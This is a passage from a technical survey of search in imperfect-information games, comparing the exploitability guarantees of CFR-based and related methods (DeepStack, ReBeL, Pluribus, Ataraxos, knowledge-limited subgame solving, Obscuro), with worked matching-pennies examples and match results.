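CFR's average strategy also isn't guaranteed to approach an equilibrium with more than two players. Each player's regret per iteration still shrinks, so their average result during the computation approaches that of the best fixed strategy against the same opponents. But the program simulates those opponents. Real players may act differently, and there is no game value that Pluribus could be sure of earning against them.

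Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to beat strong humans. In one experiment, 13 professionals took turns playing against Pluribus, five at a time, for 10,000 hands over 12 days. Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. Its steady results suggest that the professionals found no weakness they could exploit, but 12 days of play can't rule one out.

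### What each program has to remember

The table compares what the programs keep between searches. The DeepStack row describes continual re-solving without DeepStack's shortcuts.

| Program | Kept for the next search | What the opponent must not predict | Guarantee with two players |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | Its own range and a value limit for each of the opponent's hands | Nothing | Yes, up to errors that add up |
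| ReBeL | Both ranges, from the drawn iteration | Which iteration the program drew | Yes, in expectation |
| Pluribus | The range of every player still in the hand and, within a round, its frozen choices | The final iteration's strategy | None |

In two-player hold'em, DeepStack and ReBeL both store two lists of up to 1,326 numbers. DeepStack's second list limits how much the opponent can win, so it works whatever the opponent holds. ReBeL's second list is an assumption about what the opponent holds, and it is safe only because the program randomly picks the list and its matching strategy together. With six players, Pluribus may need six lists, and it also keeps the blueprint in memory.

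These lists become too long in games with many more possible hands. Kubicek and colleagues replace them with a neural network that generates possible situations, and they keep training it during each search. If the network stayed fixed while the strategy changed, later searches would optimise against outdated ranges, and the error could become large in long games.

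## Keeping every search close to one reference policy

Separate searches can return incompatible strategies when several strategies are equally good and each search can choose any of them. DeepStack restricts this choice by limiting what each of the opponent's hands can earn, and ReBeL makes it harmless with a random draw. A third approach penalizes each search for deviating from a reference policy, a strategy that all the searches share. The reference can be equal probabilities for all actions or a neural network that the program trained before play.

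### An entropy bonus leaves one equilibrium

Entropy measures how evenly a strategy spreads its probability. If a player picks heads with probability p, the entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). It is 0 when the player always makes the same choice and highest, about 0.69 (ln 2), when p is 1/2. Suppose that at every decision the acting player gets a bonus of α times the entropy of their strategy there. The same amount is subtracted from the opponent's payoff, so the game stays zero-sum.

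In Coordinated Matching Pennies, every p earns the second player 0 at s1 against an equilibrium first player. The bonus adds α times the entropy of p, so p = 1/2 is the only best answer, however small α is. A search at s2 solves the same problem and returns q = 1/2. The two answers add up to 1, although the searches share no data and may have drawn different random samples.

Perolat and colleagues proved that adding an entropy bonus of any positive size to a two-player zero-sum game leaves exactly one equilibrium in the whole game and exactly one in each subgame. Sokota and colleagues use this result to repair the public version of a game, in which players announce their strategies and an equilibrium may be exploitable in the original game. With the bonus, the part of the whole game's equilibrium that falls in any subgame play can reach must be an equilibrium there too, because otherwise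 a player could gain in the whole game by changing strategy in that subgame. Since the subgame has only one equilibrium, a search that starts from the right ranges must return that part. Applying this argument from the first move to the last shows that all the searches follow one strategy.

The right ranges are the ones this equilibrium produces for both players. Even if the real opponent plays quite differently, the program's answers still form one fixed strategy, whose guarantee holds against any opponent.

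The bonus also helps in the variant where only the second player sees the flip and a gadget accepts any strategy with p + q = 1. The bonus makes (1/2, 1/2) the only solution, and any search that runs long enough finds it.

Sokota and colleagues note that the bonus also removes the restrictions that come with ReBeL's random draw. A program can use any solver, search again at every move, and run extra iterations, which only bring it closer to the same answer. The strategy also changes smoothly with the ranges, which makes it easier for a neural network to learn. In the ordinary game, the second player's best p at s1 jumps from 1 to 0 as h, the first player's chance of heads, passes one half. With the bonus, the second player's best odds of heads to tails are e^(2(1 − 2h)/α) to 1. If α is 0.1, p falls only from 0.50 to 0.40 as h rises from 0.50 to 0.51.

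### What the bonus costs

The bonus changes the payoffs, so the equilibrium it selects is usually slightly wrong for the original game. Coordinated Matching Pennies is an exception because an even mix is already an equilibrium strategy. In the lopsided version of matching pennies, where the searcher wins 1 for matching heads and 2 for matching tails, the searcher should play heads two-thirds of the time. With α = 0.1, the bonus lowers that to 64.1%. An opponent who always picks heads then limits the searcher's average payoff to 0.641, which is 0.026 below the value of the game.

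Sokota and colleagues prove that the exploitability, averaged over the two players, is at most αT|ln ε|, where T is the number of moves in the game and ε is the smallest probability the reference policy gives to any action. For the lopsided game with α = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 × 2 × 0.69, or about 0.14. The bound is much weaker in long games. With 400 moves and 20 actions at each, α would have to be about 0.00008 to lower the bound to 0.1.

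A smaller α reduces this bias but makes the searches more sensitive to other errors. The table compares the bias in the lopsided game with two kinds of loss in Coordinated Matching Pennies. One arises when both searches wrongly assume that the first player picks heads 51% of the time. The other arises when both searches have the right range but stop 0.0001 short of the best achievable score, on the same side of one half.

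| α | Bias in the lopsided game | Loss from a 51% range | Loss from stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 0.026 | 0.20 | 0.045 |
| 0.01 | 0.0023 | 0.96 | 0.14 |

The last column grows because the bonus is nearly flat around its peak. Moving p away from one half by x lowers the bonus by only about 2αx², so when α is small, a search can be almost optimal and still return a p far from one half. Exact searches agree because the optimum is unique, but approximate searches agree only if their errors are small compared with the bonus.

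A solver can avoid much of the bias by starting with a large α and gradually reducing it. Sokota and colleagues tested this on the public versions of Kuhn poker and of rock, paper, scissors with double stakes for scissors. Without a bonus, the solver approached an equilibrium of the public version of rock, paper, scissors, but its strategy remained highly exploitable in the original game. With a fixed bonus, exploitability was lower but stayed above zero. With a shrinking bonus, it went to zero. The Kuhn poker results followed the same pattern. Both games were small enough for the solver to handle in full, and Sokota and colleagues left a large-scale comparison with ReBeL and *Student of Games* to future work.

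### One step from a shared policy

A search from a public belief state still has to find a strategy for every hand the players could hold. *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (Sokota, Farina and colleagues, 2023) proposes a kind of search that avoids this.

Each iteration of an iterative solver updates a strategy for the whole game, but a program in the middle of a match needs only the new probabilities at its current information state. Sokota and colleagues call a search update-equivalent to a solver if, at any information state, the search plays with the same probabilities that the solver's strategy would have there after one more iteration. Separate searches then all play parts of one strategy, the solver's next one, although the program never computes it in full.

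This works only with solvers whose latest strategy is good in itself. CFR doesn't qualify, because only its average strategy converges. With a suitable solver, the search has four steps:

1. It samples a hidden situation that fits everything the player has seen, assuming that everyone has followed the shared policy so far.
2. For each legal action, it plays out the game from there with the shared policy.
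3. It repeats this many times and averages the results, which gives an estimated value q(a) for each action a.
4. It applies the solver's formula to the shared policy's probabilities at this information state.

For zero-sum games, Sokota and colleagues use a solver called magnetic mirror descent. It maximizes the average value of the actions minus two penalties. One penalty, with weight β, is for moving away from the current policy π. The other, with weight α, is for moving away from a fixed policy ρ, called the magnet. Both use the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The new probability of each action is proportional to

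[e^(q(a)) × π(a)^β × ρ(a)^α]^(1/(α + β)).

Without the magnet, the strategies can cycle or behave chaotically from one iteration to the next, even in rock, paper, scissors. If ρ gives every action the same probability, the magnet has the same effect as the entropy bonus.

Suppose the shared policy in Coordinated Matching Pennies has the first player picking heads 51% of the time and the second player using the equilibrium strategy, which picks heads with probability 0.6 in one state and 0.4 in the other. Unsafe solving would always return tails in both states and lose 1 per match to a first player who always picks tails. With β = 1 and no magnet, a single step multiplies the odds of heads by e^(−0.04) in each state. The searches then return heads probabilities of 0.59 and 0.39, which lose 0.02 per match to the same opponent. If the shared policy has the first player picking heads exactly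 half the time, both searches leave the second player's probabilities unchanged.

The example also shows that a single step can make a strategy slightly worse. Sokota and colleagues prove that the step never lowers the result in fully cooperative games if it is small enough and the value estimates are exact. They have no such proof for zero-sum games and rely on experiments in which magnetic mirror descent reliably approached an equilibrium.

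### When there are too many hidden situations to list

Public belief states become less useful as hidden information grows. If the players share no knowledge except the number of moves that have passed, a subgame contains every decision that a player could face at that point. In a game with no public information, the subgame is the whole game. Update-equivalent search uses all its computation on the player's actual information state. It needs a way to sample the possible hidden situations, but not a list of them.

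Sokota and colleagues tested the cooperative version of their method, without a magnet, in Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and score up to 25 points together. In the standard two-player game, their search averaged 24.62 points and took about two seconds per move, while the best earlier method scored the same but took three minutes. In a harder version with seven cards per player, the new search scored 24.28, compared with 24.18 for the best earlier methods. When the steps were too large, the players' behaviour moved too far from the shared policy that the search uses to sample hidden cards and play out the game, and the gain shrank.

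They also tested the zero-sum version in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and a small form of Dark Hex, two games in which players don't see each other's moves. The shared policy chose moves at random, and the search could use only ten sampled situations. On a scale from 0 to 100, search reduced the policy's estimated exploitability from 78 to 50 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and from 74 to 50 in Dark Hex. Without search, policies trained with magnetic mirror descent for 10 million steps reached 15 and 20. One step from a poor shared policy therefore helps but doesn't replace a good one. The estimates come from opponents trained to exploit each policy, so the true exploitability could be higher.

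### Ataraxos

In Stratego, each side has 40 pieces, and the opponent can't see what a piece is until it fights. The hidden pieces can be arranged in more than 10^33 ways. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* how their program Ataraxos uses update equivalence. One neural network provides the shared policy for choosing moves and estimates who will win. A second generates likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces.

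Before each move, Ataraxos plays out 1,000 continuations, divided among the legal moves. Each continuation starts with one of those moves, and then the shared policy plays both sides for another 39 moves. A move's value is the average of the network's estimates at the end of its continuations, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Ataraxos then applies the formula above with β = 0.02 for the shared policy and α = 0.002 for the magnet, and draws its move at random from the resulting probabilities.

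With these weights, when the shared policy and the magnet give two moves the same probability, a value only 0.02 higher makes Ataraxos play one move about 2.5 times as often as the other. But the shared policy still has a strong influence. If it favours one move over another by 1,000 to 1, the less favoured move needs a value about 0.14 higher for Ataraxos to play both equally often.

Sokota and colleagues measured the effect of the penalties with Elo ratings, a scale on which a lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected score of about 91%. The shared policy had a rating of 2095 without search and 2218 with it. When they removed the penalty for leaving the shared policy, the rating dropped to 1733, far below the policy without search. They explain that the search then adapts too closely to peculiarities of the network that other opponents don't share. Unsafe solving has the same weakness.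 Too large a penalty also lowered the rating, to 2160 with a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.02.

In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1, taking about 1.3 seconds per move. Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, and the series lasted three weeks, so he had time to look for a weakness he could exploit repeatedly. Twenty games can't rule one out, but they are a harder test than games against opponents who don't know what they are facing.

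Two series in Barrage Stratego, a shorter version with fewer pieces, show more directly how much the search contributes. The shared policy alone beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws. With search, the program won the next series by 31 to 14, with 5 draws, even though Niemeijer had already played 50 games against the same policy.

Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 to train. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, cost between $3 million and $4.5 million. They also note that their search is limited to imitating a single step, so extra thinking time only makes the imitation more accurate.

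### Training the network during play

Kubicek and colleagues try to overcome this limit by continuing to train the network for as many steps as time allows. The strategy can go further wrong with more steps, so they test two ways of controlling it.

The first is a gadget game that the program never builds. Instead, a small temporary network makes the opponent's choice between following and terminating. Each training step goes as follows:

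1. A belief network samples a hidden situation, in proportion to the chance that luck and the searcher's own play lead there.
2. The program plays the game out from that situation with its current strategy.
3. It compares the opponent's result with the value that the original network gives the opponent there, and adjusts the temporary network towards the better of following and terminating.
4. It updates the main network, scaling the update by the probability that the opponent follows.

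Because of the last step, situations the opponent would decline have little influence on the new strategy. Kubicek and colleagues chose the re-solving gadget because it adds only a choice between two actions. In the max-margin gadget, the opponent would have to choose among all their information states at the start of the subgame, and the number of these states is unknown in a large game.

The second way keeps the unsafe assumption that both players have followed the original strategy, but adds a KL penalty with weight η for moving away from a reference policy. Normal training with this algorithm regularly updates the reference to match the latest strategy, so that the strategy can converge to an equilibrium. In an unsafe search, the same updates let the strategy drift towards a best reply to the assumed opponent. Kubicek and colleagues therefore keep the reference fixed at the original strategy.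 More training then only brings the search closer to one penalised solution.

### How far a fixed reference lets the strategy move

Suppose the reference strategies have exploitability ε, added up over both players, and R is the largest possible payoff. Kubicek and colleagues prove that the equilibrium of the game with the penalty has exploitability of at most

ε + R√(4ε/η).

The proof first uses the fact that the players can't gain more than ε in total by moving away from the reference. They won't accept penalties that add up to more than this gain, so the total KL divergence from the reference is at most ε/η. A standard inequality then bounds the change in the probabilities in terms of the square root of the divergence. This limits how much the payoffs can change and explains the square root in the bound.

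For R = 1, ε = 0.0001 and η = 0.1, the bound is 0.0001 + √0.004, or about 0.063, which is more than 600 times the exploitability of the reference. Because of the square root, making the reference 100 times less exploitable tightens the bound only about tenfold. With ε = 0.01, the bound would be about 0.64, which is of little use in a game where a player can win or lose at most 1. So the guarantee is meaningful only when the reference is already very close to equilibrium.

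The theorem also doesn't cover the way the program plays. It applies to normal-form strategies, which give a probability to each complete plan for the game, and to sequence-form strategies, which give a probability to each sequence of a player's own actions. A neural network gives probabilities separately at each information state. The theorem also assumes that the program solves the whole game at once. If it solves subgames separately, the bound holds within each subgame, but the exploitability of the combined strategy can exceed it.

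Keeping every search close to a fixed reference limits the mismatch between them but doesn't remove it. In Coordinated Matching Pennies, if the first player picks heads half the time in the reference, penalised searches return the reference's p at s1 and q at s2, which are compatible if they were in the reference. If the first player picks heads 51% of the time in the reference, both searches move towards tails. With η = 0.1, they change (p, q) from (0.6, 0.4) to about (0.50, 0.31), which loses 0.19 per match.

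### What the experiments found

Kubicek and colleagues first tried both methods on rock, paper, scissors and the lopsided matching pennies, starting from strategies with exploitability below 0.02. The search's strategy gradually became an exploitable best reply when the reference moved, but stayed close to equilibrium when it was fixed. The gadget made the strategy worse at first because the temporary network started with random weights. Exploitability then settled slightly above its starting level.

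They then searched at every decision in three small games: five-card Goofspiel, Leduc poker and Battleship on a 2×2 board. For each game, they used strategies from the beginning, middle and end of training, and gave the search 2, 5 or 10 seconds per decision. They merged all the results into one strategy and measured its exploitability. Every method improved the weak strategies, and the gadget improved them most. By contrast, unsafe solving often did better than the gadget in earlier work on table-based solvers. This may be partly because the fixed reference holds unsafe solving back.

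The slight decline in strong strategies mentioned earlier occurred with the gadget in Goofspiel and Leduc poker, even when the search had more time. Kubicek and colleagues suspect sampling noise, but also that the early searches had not converged and that their errors accumulated in the later ones.

In larger games, where exploitability couldn't be computed, searching programs played against programs that didn't search. The non-searching programs came from separate training runs and spent the same extra time on further training from the start of the game. In Battleship, searching programs won more than 80% of their matches. Update-equivalent search gained much less in this game, probably because it makes only one step.

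Unsafe solving with a fixed reference often beat the gadget in these matches. Kubicek and colleagues suggest that scaling the updates by the opponent's chance of following may slow learning with the gadget. But the opponents were not trying to exploit the searching program, so the matches don't show which method is harder to exploit.

After every match, the program resets its network to the original weights. In early experiments without this reset, training in one subgame seemed to change the strategy in others, and the program's overall play got worse. One network produces the probabilities for all information states, so an update for one can affect the rest. In Coordinated Matching Pennies, suppose training at s1 raises p from 0.5 to 0.6 and also raises q to 0.6. If the program kept these weights, it would lose 0.2 per match to a first player who always picks heads.

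Within a match, the program instead keeps its weights from one search to the next, because the gadget's guarantee requires it. Kubicek and colleagues leave open how a program could keep what it learns in one match without playing worse in others.

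## Searches that cover only part of the hidden possibilities

Re-solving with a gadget game starts from every situation in the public state. In two-player Texas hold'em, a public state has at most about 1.6 million situations, one for each way of dealing both players' cards. In Fog of War chess, where players see only the squares that their own pieces can move to, it can have more than 10^18.

A program can avoid listing the public state by taking a single update-equivalent step from a shared policy, as Ataraxos does in Stratego. Another approach keeps the gadget game but includes only part of the public state.

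### Counting the links between situations

If one player can't tell situation A from situation B, and the other can't tell B from C, then A and C belong to the same public state. In A, the first player can rule out C, but has to allow for an opponent who thinks C is possible. Chains of such links can be long. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* gives two Fog of War chess positions, each after only two moves per side, that are nine links apart. A search of the public state from either position would have to include the other.

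In *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (2021), Zhang and Sandholm proposed counting the links and leaving out distant situations. The order-1 set contains the situations the player considers possible. The order-2 set adds every situation the opponent might consider possible in one of those. The order-3 set adds what the player might consider possible in any of these, and so on up to the whole public state. Their method, knowledge-limited subgame solving, lets the program change its strategy only within the order-k set. They mostly studied k = 1.

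A small example adapted from theirs shows what the program keeps. Chance picks a number from 1 to 4. The searcher learns only whether it is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). The opponent learns only whether it is 1, 4 or in between. Both then choose heads or tails at the same time. If both choose heads, the opponent pays the searcher the number. If both choose tails, the opponent pays 5 minus the number. Otherwise nobody pays.

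All four numbers are in one public state, because the searcher can't tell 1 from 2, the opponent can't tell 2 from 3, and the searcher can't tell 3 from 4. Suppose the searcher's blueprint always picks heads half the time, and the searcher learns that the number is low. The program then does the following:

1. It keeps 1 and 2, and looks for a new strategy there.
2. It freezes the searcher's play at 3. An opponent who sees an in-between number can't tell 2 from 3, so 3 still influences that opponent's choice. But with the searcher's play fixed, the opponent's average payment at 3 depends only on the opponent: 3/2 for heads and 1 for tails. The program adds these amounts to the opponent's payments for an in-between number and deletes the rest of situation 3.
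3. It deletes 4 completely. An opponent who sees a 4 knows the number, so the searcher's play with a low number can't affect them.
4. It builds the usual gadget, with one limit for each of the opponent's remaining information states. Against the blueprint, the opponent can pay as little as 1/2 after a 1, and as little as 5/2 in total over 2 and 3.

Let p be the searcher's new probability of heads with a low number. An opponent with an in-between number pays 2p + 3/2 for heads and 3(1 − p) + 1 for tails. The first amount is at least 5/2 only if p is at least 1/2, and the second only if p is at most 1/2, so the search returns the blueprint's p of 1/2.

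If chance could pick any number up to 1,000, the public state would contain 1,000 situations, but the search would still keep two and add at most two more. Zhang and Sandholm save further space in chess by merging different sequences of moves that lead to the same position. Merging them is slightly wrong because the opponent may have learned different things from each sequence. Zhang and Sandholm expect the error to matter little in chess, but it could make a program too optimistic in poker.

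### Each search corrects the whole error

DeepStack runs the same search whatever cards it holds. A knowledge-limited search can't do this, because the situations it keeps depend on what the player knows. Two information states in the same public state therefore get different searches.

Freezing can still make these searches agree, because they adapt to the same blueprint. In the version of Coordinated Matching Pennies in which only the second player sees the flip, a search of the whole public state may return any strategy with p + q = 1, so separate searches can choose incompatible values of p and q. A knowledge-limited search in s1 instead freezes q at the blueprint's value, and one in s2 freezes p. If the blueprint is (0.6, 0.4), the only correct answer is 0.6 in s1 and 0.4 in s2.

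The problem arises when the blueprint is slightly wrong. In Zhang and Sandholm's counterexample, chance draws one of N numbers and shows it only to the searcher. The players then play matching pennies, and the opponent wins if the choices match. Suppose N is 100 and the blueprint plays heads 50.5% of the time, whatever the number. An opponent who always picks heads then gains an average of 0.01 per game.

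Suppose the searcher sees the number 17 and runs a max-margin search before either player chooses. The search treats the play with the other 99 numbers as fixed, so it can bring the overall frequency of heads down to 50% only by playing heads 0.5% of the time with 17. The same happens with every other number. The program therefore plays tails 99.5% of the time, and an opponent who always picks tails gains 0.99 per match.

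Any one of these searches alone would have made the blueprint perfect, but together they correct the same error 100 times, which raises exploitability 99-fold. Zhang and Sandholm prove that the increase can be proportional to the size of the game.

### Affine equilibria

Zhang and Sandholm prove that if the blueprint is an exact equilibrium strategy, order-1 searches at every information state produce an affine equilibrium strategy. This is a weighted sum of equilibrium strategies in which the weights add up to 1 but may be negative or greater than 1. The sum is always an equilibrium strategy if no weight is negative, but otherwise it may not be.

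In the hidden-flip game, every such sum has p + q = 1, so it is an equilibrium strategy. To see what can go wrong, suppose the first player can choose only between heads and passing, and passing earns 0. Heads earns p + q − 1 on average, so the second player does not lose on average as long as p + q is at most 1. Let the blueprint be (0.2, 0.2). A search in s1, again started before either player chooses, treats q = 0.2 as fixed. The first player will pass as long as p is at most 0.8, so all these values of p are equally good and the search may return 0.8. The search in s2 may likewise return q = 0.8.

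The combined strategy is (0.8, 0.8), and a first player who picks heads gains 0.6 per match. It is an affine equilibrium strategy because

(0.8, 0.8) = (0.8, 0.2) + (0.2, 0.8) − (0.2, 0.2).

All three strategies on the right are equilibrium strategies, and their weights are 1, 1 and −1.

An opponent who plays an equilibrium strategy can't exploit such a combination. As explained earlier, when both players use equilibrium strategies, each gets exactly the value of the game, even if the strategies come from different equilibria. So each strategy in the sum earns the value against this opponent, and because the weights add up to 1, the weighted sum earns it too. In the example, the first player's only equilibrium strategy is to pass, which earns 0 against (0.8, 0.8). Picking heads isn't an equilibrium strategy because it would lose 1 per match to a second player who always picks tails.

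Zhang and Sandholm conclude that anyone who exploits an affine equilibrium strategy must become exploitable in turn. This gives little protection to a program that runs the same searches in every match, because the program never switches to always picking tails. The first player can pick heads forever and gain 0.6 each time, so the program isn't sound.

The theorem also holds only if the blueprint is an exact equilibrium. In the 100-number game, the blueprint is within 0.01 of equilibrium and every affine equilibrium strategy is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, yet the searches produce a strategy with exploitability 0.99. The theorem is proved only for order 1 and, by a different argument, for the whole public state. At the orders in between, a search also computes strategies for information states that the player knows are false, and the program may never play those strategies. Zhang and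 Sandholm leave these cases open.

### Two restrictions that restore safety

A program can keep its guarantee by writing each search result permanently into the blueprint. It keeps playing the old blueprint during the current match and uses the new result only in later matches. Zhang and Sandholm prove that these updates never increase the blueprint's exploitability. In the 100-number game, the first search changes the play with 17, which brings the overall frequency of heads to exactly 50%. A later search for 18 uses the updated blueprint and finds nothing to correct.

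If the program played its new answer immediately, an opponent who always picks tails would gain 0.99 in the first match. PlayCache loses its first match for a similar reason. The drawback of waiting is that the program must store every result, and a result helps only if a later match returns to the same part of the game.

Another way is to search at only some information states. Two of the player's information states conflict if some information state of the opponent is compatible with both. Zhang and Sandholm prove that if the blueprint is an ε-equilibrium strategy, the strategy that results from searching only within a set of non-conflicting states is one too. The program must choose the set without regard to the current match, and the set must include the player's earlier information states leading to each member.

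The program can choose the set at random so that every state is sometimes searched. In the 100-number game, all the numbers conflict, so the program can search each number in only one match in 100. It then plays heads 0.99 × 50.5% + 0.01 × 0.5% of the time, or exactly 50%. In the game where the searcher learns only whether a number is low or high, the two states conflict, so the program can search in half its matches. In a longer version, only neighbouring states conflict, so the share stays at half however many numbers there are.

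### Exploitability experiments

Zhang and Sandholm also measured what happens without either restriction. They searched at every information state, using order 1 and max-margin. They made the blueprints deliberately weak by using the least exploitable strategy that plays every action with probability at least 0.25/m, where m is the number of actions available at that decision. This creates systematic errors that many searches could overcorrect. The table shows some of the results, with payoffs scaled from −1 to 1.

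| Game | Exploitability of the blueprint | After searching everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 4 cards, prizes in increasing order | 0.17 | 0 |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards, prizes in random order | 0.171 | 0.077 |
| Liar's Dice, five-sided die | 0.181 | 0.125 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.0124 | 0.0015 |
| Dark Hex, 2×2 board | 0.0683 | 0.0625 |
| Leduc poker | 0.0207 | 0.0191 |
| Matching pennies with 100 linked numbers | 0.0013 | 0.0098 |

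Search reduced exploitability in every game except the last, a longer version of the four-number example, where it raised exploitability to about 7.5 times the blueprint's. When the blueprints were exact equilibrium strategies, the searches left exploitability at zero in every game.

These results are encouraging, but the recreational games in the table are small and have small public states. In Kuhn poker, a search for an opener who holds the King leaves out only the two deals in which the responder holds it. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about games where the search leaves out almost all of the public state.

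In larger games, Kubicek and colleagues compared searches of the whole public state with knowledge-limited searches, which started only from the situations the player considered possible. In matches, extra thinking time helped the searches of the whole public state but seemed to make the knowledge-limited ones worse. One possible reason is that a longer search adapts more closely to its own model of the game, including that model's omissions. They also point out that a penalty for leaving a fixed reference policy limits how far either kind of search can move from that policy, whereas the gadget's guarantee needs extra constraints to cover a knowledge-limited search.

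### Limiting the opponent instead

In *Opponent-Limited Online Search for Imperfect Information Games*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2023) require the new strategy to do at least as well as the blueprint, from the current information state onward, against every strategy the opponent could use. They prove that the resulting method, Safe-1-KLSS, is safe.

A program's total payoff against any opponent is the sum of what it earns through each of its information states. If no search lowers its own part of the sum for any opponent, the total can't fall, however many separate searches there are. In the 100-number game, playing heads less often with 17 would do worse against an opponent who picks tails, and playing it more often would do worse against one who picks heads, so the search has to keep the blueprint's 50.5%. In the game with passing, the search may lower p below 0.2 but can't raise it, so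 it can't return 0.8.

For even larger games, Liu and colleagues propose opponent-limited subgame solving, which makes the subgame much smaller by restricting how the opponent can reach it and act in it. In medium-sized poker games, both methods were orders of magnitude faster than searching the whole public state. The opponent-limited search also significantly improved a program's play in a two-player form of Mahjong, where the whole public state is too large to search.

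Its guarantee is weaker, and Liu and colleagues say that it preserves "some safety in the limit". A search that considers only some of the opponent's strategies protects the program only against those strategies and mixtures of them. If a search in the 100-number game considered only opponents who pick tails, always playing heads would look perfect, but a real opponent who picked heads would win every match.

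### Obscuro unfreezes the player's other information states

Zhang and Sandholm built their first Fog of War chess program in 2021, using order-1 searches of limited depth. It lost 9–1 to Luis Chan, then chess.com's top-rated player of the game, although it often gained an advantage before the endgame. They released its successor, Obscuro, in June 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

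Obscuro keeps the same situations as the order-1 search, but optimises the player's strategy in all of them together, including those that only the opponent considers possible, where the order-1 search freezes it. This method, called knowledge-limited unfrozen subgame solving (KLUSS), amounts to treating the order-2 set as if it were the whole public state.

In the 100-number game, an unfrozen search can play heads half the time with every number instead of having to correct the whole error with a single number. But it also loses the protection that freezing gave. In the hidden-flip game, unfrozen searches in s1 and s2 can produce incompatible strategies, just as searches of the whole public state can, even if the blueprint was an exact equilibrium strategy.

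Zhang and Sandholm stopped freezing part of the tree for practical reasons. Freezing made the 2021 program faster because that program solved its subgames by linear programming, but it doesn't help a solver based on CFR, which has to visit the frozen part of the tree anyway. Obscuro's strategies deep in the tree are also poor, so letting them improve is useful.

The change also helps with bluffing. In one of Obscuro's games, White captured with a bishop on a defended square, bluffing that a queen protected the bishop. Black couldn't tell where the queen was, so recapturing would have risked Black's own queen. To judge such a bluff, a program has to consider what it would do in the positions that the opponent fears. The 2021 program lost track of those positions once play passed the depth of its earlier search, whereas Obscuro can keep them and search them further.

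### From one move to the next

Obscuro has no blueprint for the whole game. It uses the strategy from its previous search instead. Each move goes as follows:

1. It updates a complete list of the positions that fit everything it has seen. Over 1,000 games, the list contained about 17,000 positions on average.
2. It takes the tree from its last search and deletes every position outside the order-2 set.
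3. If the tree contains fewer than 256 of the positions on the list, it adds others at random until there are 256, or until the list runs out. In each added position it assumes that the opponent knows the exact position.
4. It builds the gadget game. The limits for the old positions come from the last search, with an allowance for what the opponent seems to have given up earlier. For a new position, the limit is based on the lower of two numbers: the estimate of the ordinary chess program Stockfish and the value that Obscuro expected from the game after its last search.
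5. It solves the game with a fast variant of CFR while expanding the tree, and uses Stockfish to evaluate the new positions.

For the old positions, Obscuro computes the limits from both players' strategies in the last search. It doesn't use the opponent's best replies, because best replies to an inaccurate strategy deep in the tree would give unreliable values. DeepStack takes a similar shortcut.

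Carrying the tree forward links the successive searches of one match, but it doesn't link searches at different information states in different matches, which may start from different trees and random samples. The sampling also affects bluffs, because an opponent who knows the exact position can't be fooled.

Obscuro chooses its move from the solver's final iteration, although only the average over iterations is known to converge. Zhang and Sandholm argue that small variations in processor speed make the stopping point random, so the program in effect mixes its last few strategies. They also found that the players could typically gain about half a pawn by deviating from the final strategies within the searched tree.

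Obscuro randomizes among up to three moves only if the new strategy keeps the opponent within the limits. Otherwise it plays the single most probable move. In a 1,000-game match, it scored 70.2% against a version without these restrictions.

Some randomness remains necessary, because an informed opponent could play against a predictable player as if the whole board were visible. Obscuro's early queen attacks on the king are an example. In 10,000 games against itself, ten ended within six moves per side, all because one player failed to guard against such an attack. Zhang and Sandholm think that most or all of these games may be part of optimal play, since guarding against every threat also has drawbacks.

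### Match results and missing guarantees

Obscuro scored 85.1% against the 2021 program over 1,000 games, with 834 wins, 33 draws and 133 losses. Against people with chess.com ratings from 1450 to 2006, it won 97 of 100 completed games. It then beat the top-ranked player by 16 games to 4 over two days, and the player had a night to study the first ten games. Obscuro ran on a desktop computer with a six-core processor.

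Zhang and Sandholm ran other matches to find where this strength came from. Obscuro scored 58% against a version that froze strategies as the 2021 program did. When they replaced Stockfish's evaluation with a simple count of pieces and visible squares, the weakened program scored only 18.1% against the full one, but still 55% against the 2021 program. Doubling the thinking time from 1/16 to 1/8 of a second gave a score of 56.4% against the faster version, while doubling it from 8 to 16 seconds gave 52.3%.

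The developers don't claim that Obscuro's searches are safe. *General search techniques* says that the deleted part of the tree can matter to the decision, so both the frozen and unfrozen methods can fail in theory, though they often work in practice. The usual guarantee, that search won't make a program more exploitable than its blueprint, is also hard to apply because Obscuro's old and new strategies each cover only part of the game, so neither has an exploitability in the full game to compare. Zhang and Sandholm offer the intuition, without proof, that search helps most when the old strategy is poor, as it usually is deep in the tree.

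They do prove that their way of growing the tree reaches an ε-equilibrium of any finite game, given unlimited time. Like the theorem for Online Outcome Sampling, this result covers a single search of one game and doesn't show that the answers from many searches are compatible. They rejected Liu and colleagues' safe method because it would keep Obscuro close to a weak earlier strategy and delete the positions it needs for long bluffs.

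## What unsound search costs in actual play

Obscuro beat the top-ranked Fog of War chess player although nobody has proved that its separate searches produce compatible strategies, so a program may not need the sound methods in the previous sections to play well. Soundness protects a program against an opponent who knows how it works and plays the best reply. Most opponents don't know how the program works and aren't looking for its weaknesses. Suppose a program plays second in Coordinated Matching Pennies, and the first players it meets pick heads 45% of the time on average. A program that always plays heads wins 0.1 per match against them on average, while one with an equilibrium strategy only breaks even. The program that always plays heads could lose every match, but only to an opponent who has noticed the pattern.

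Two unsound methods are still popular, partly because they work in games with too many hidden situations to list.

### Solving sampled positions face up

Perfect information Monte Carlo search (PIMC) solves sampled positions as if nothing were hidden and plays the move with the best average result. It has two classic errors, strategy fusion and non-locality. Another version searches each sampled position separately and averages the resulting move probabilities, which is closer to a vote. In *MAPLE*, Li, Guei and colleagues (2026) say the reason for this change is that values from different positions aren't on a common scale and may favour lucky positions.

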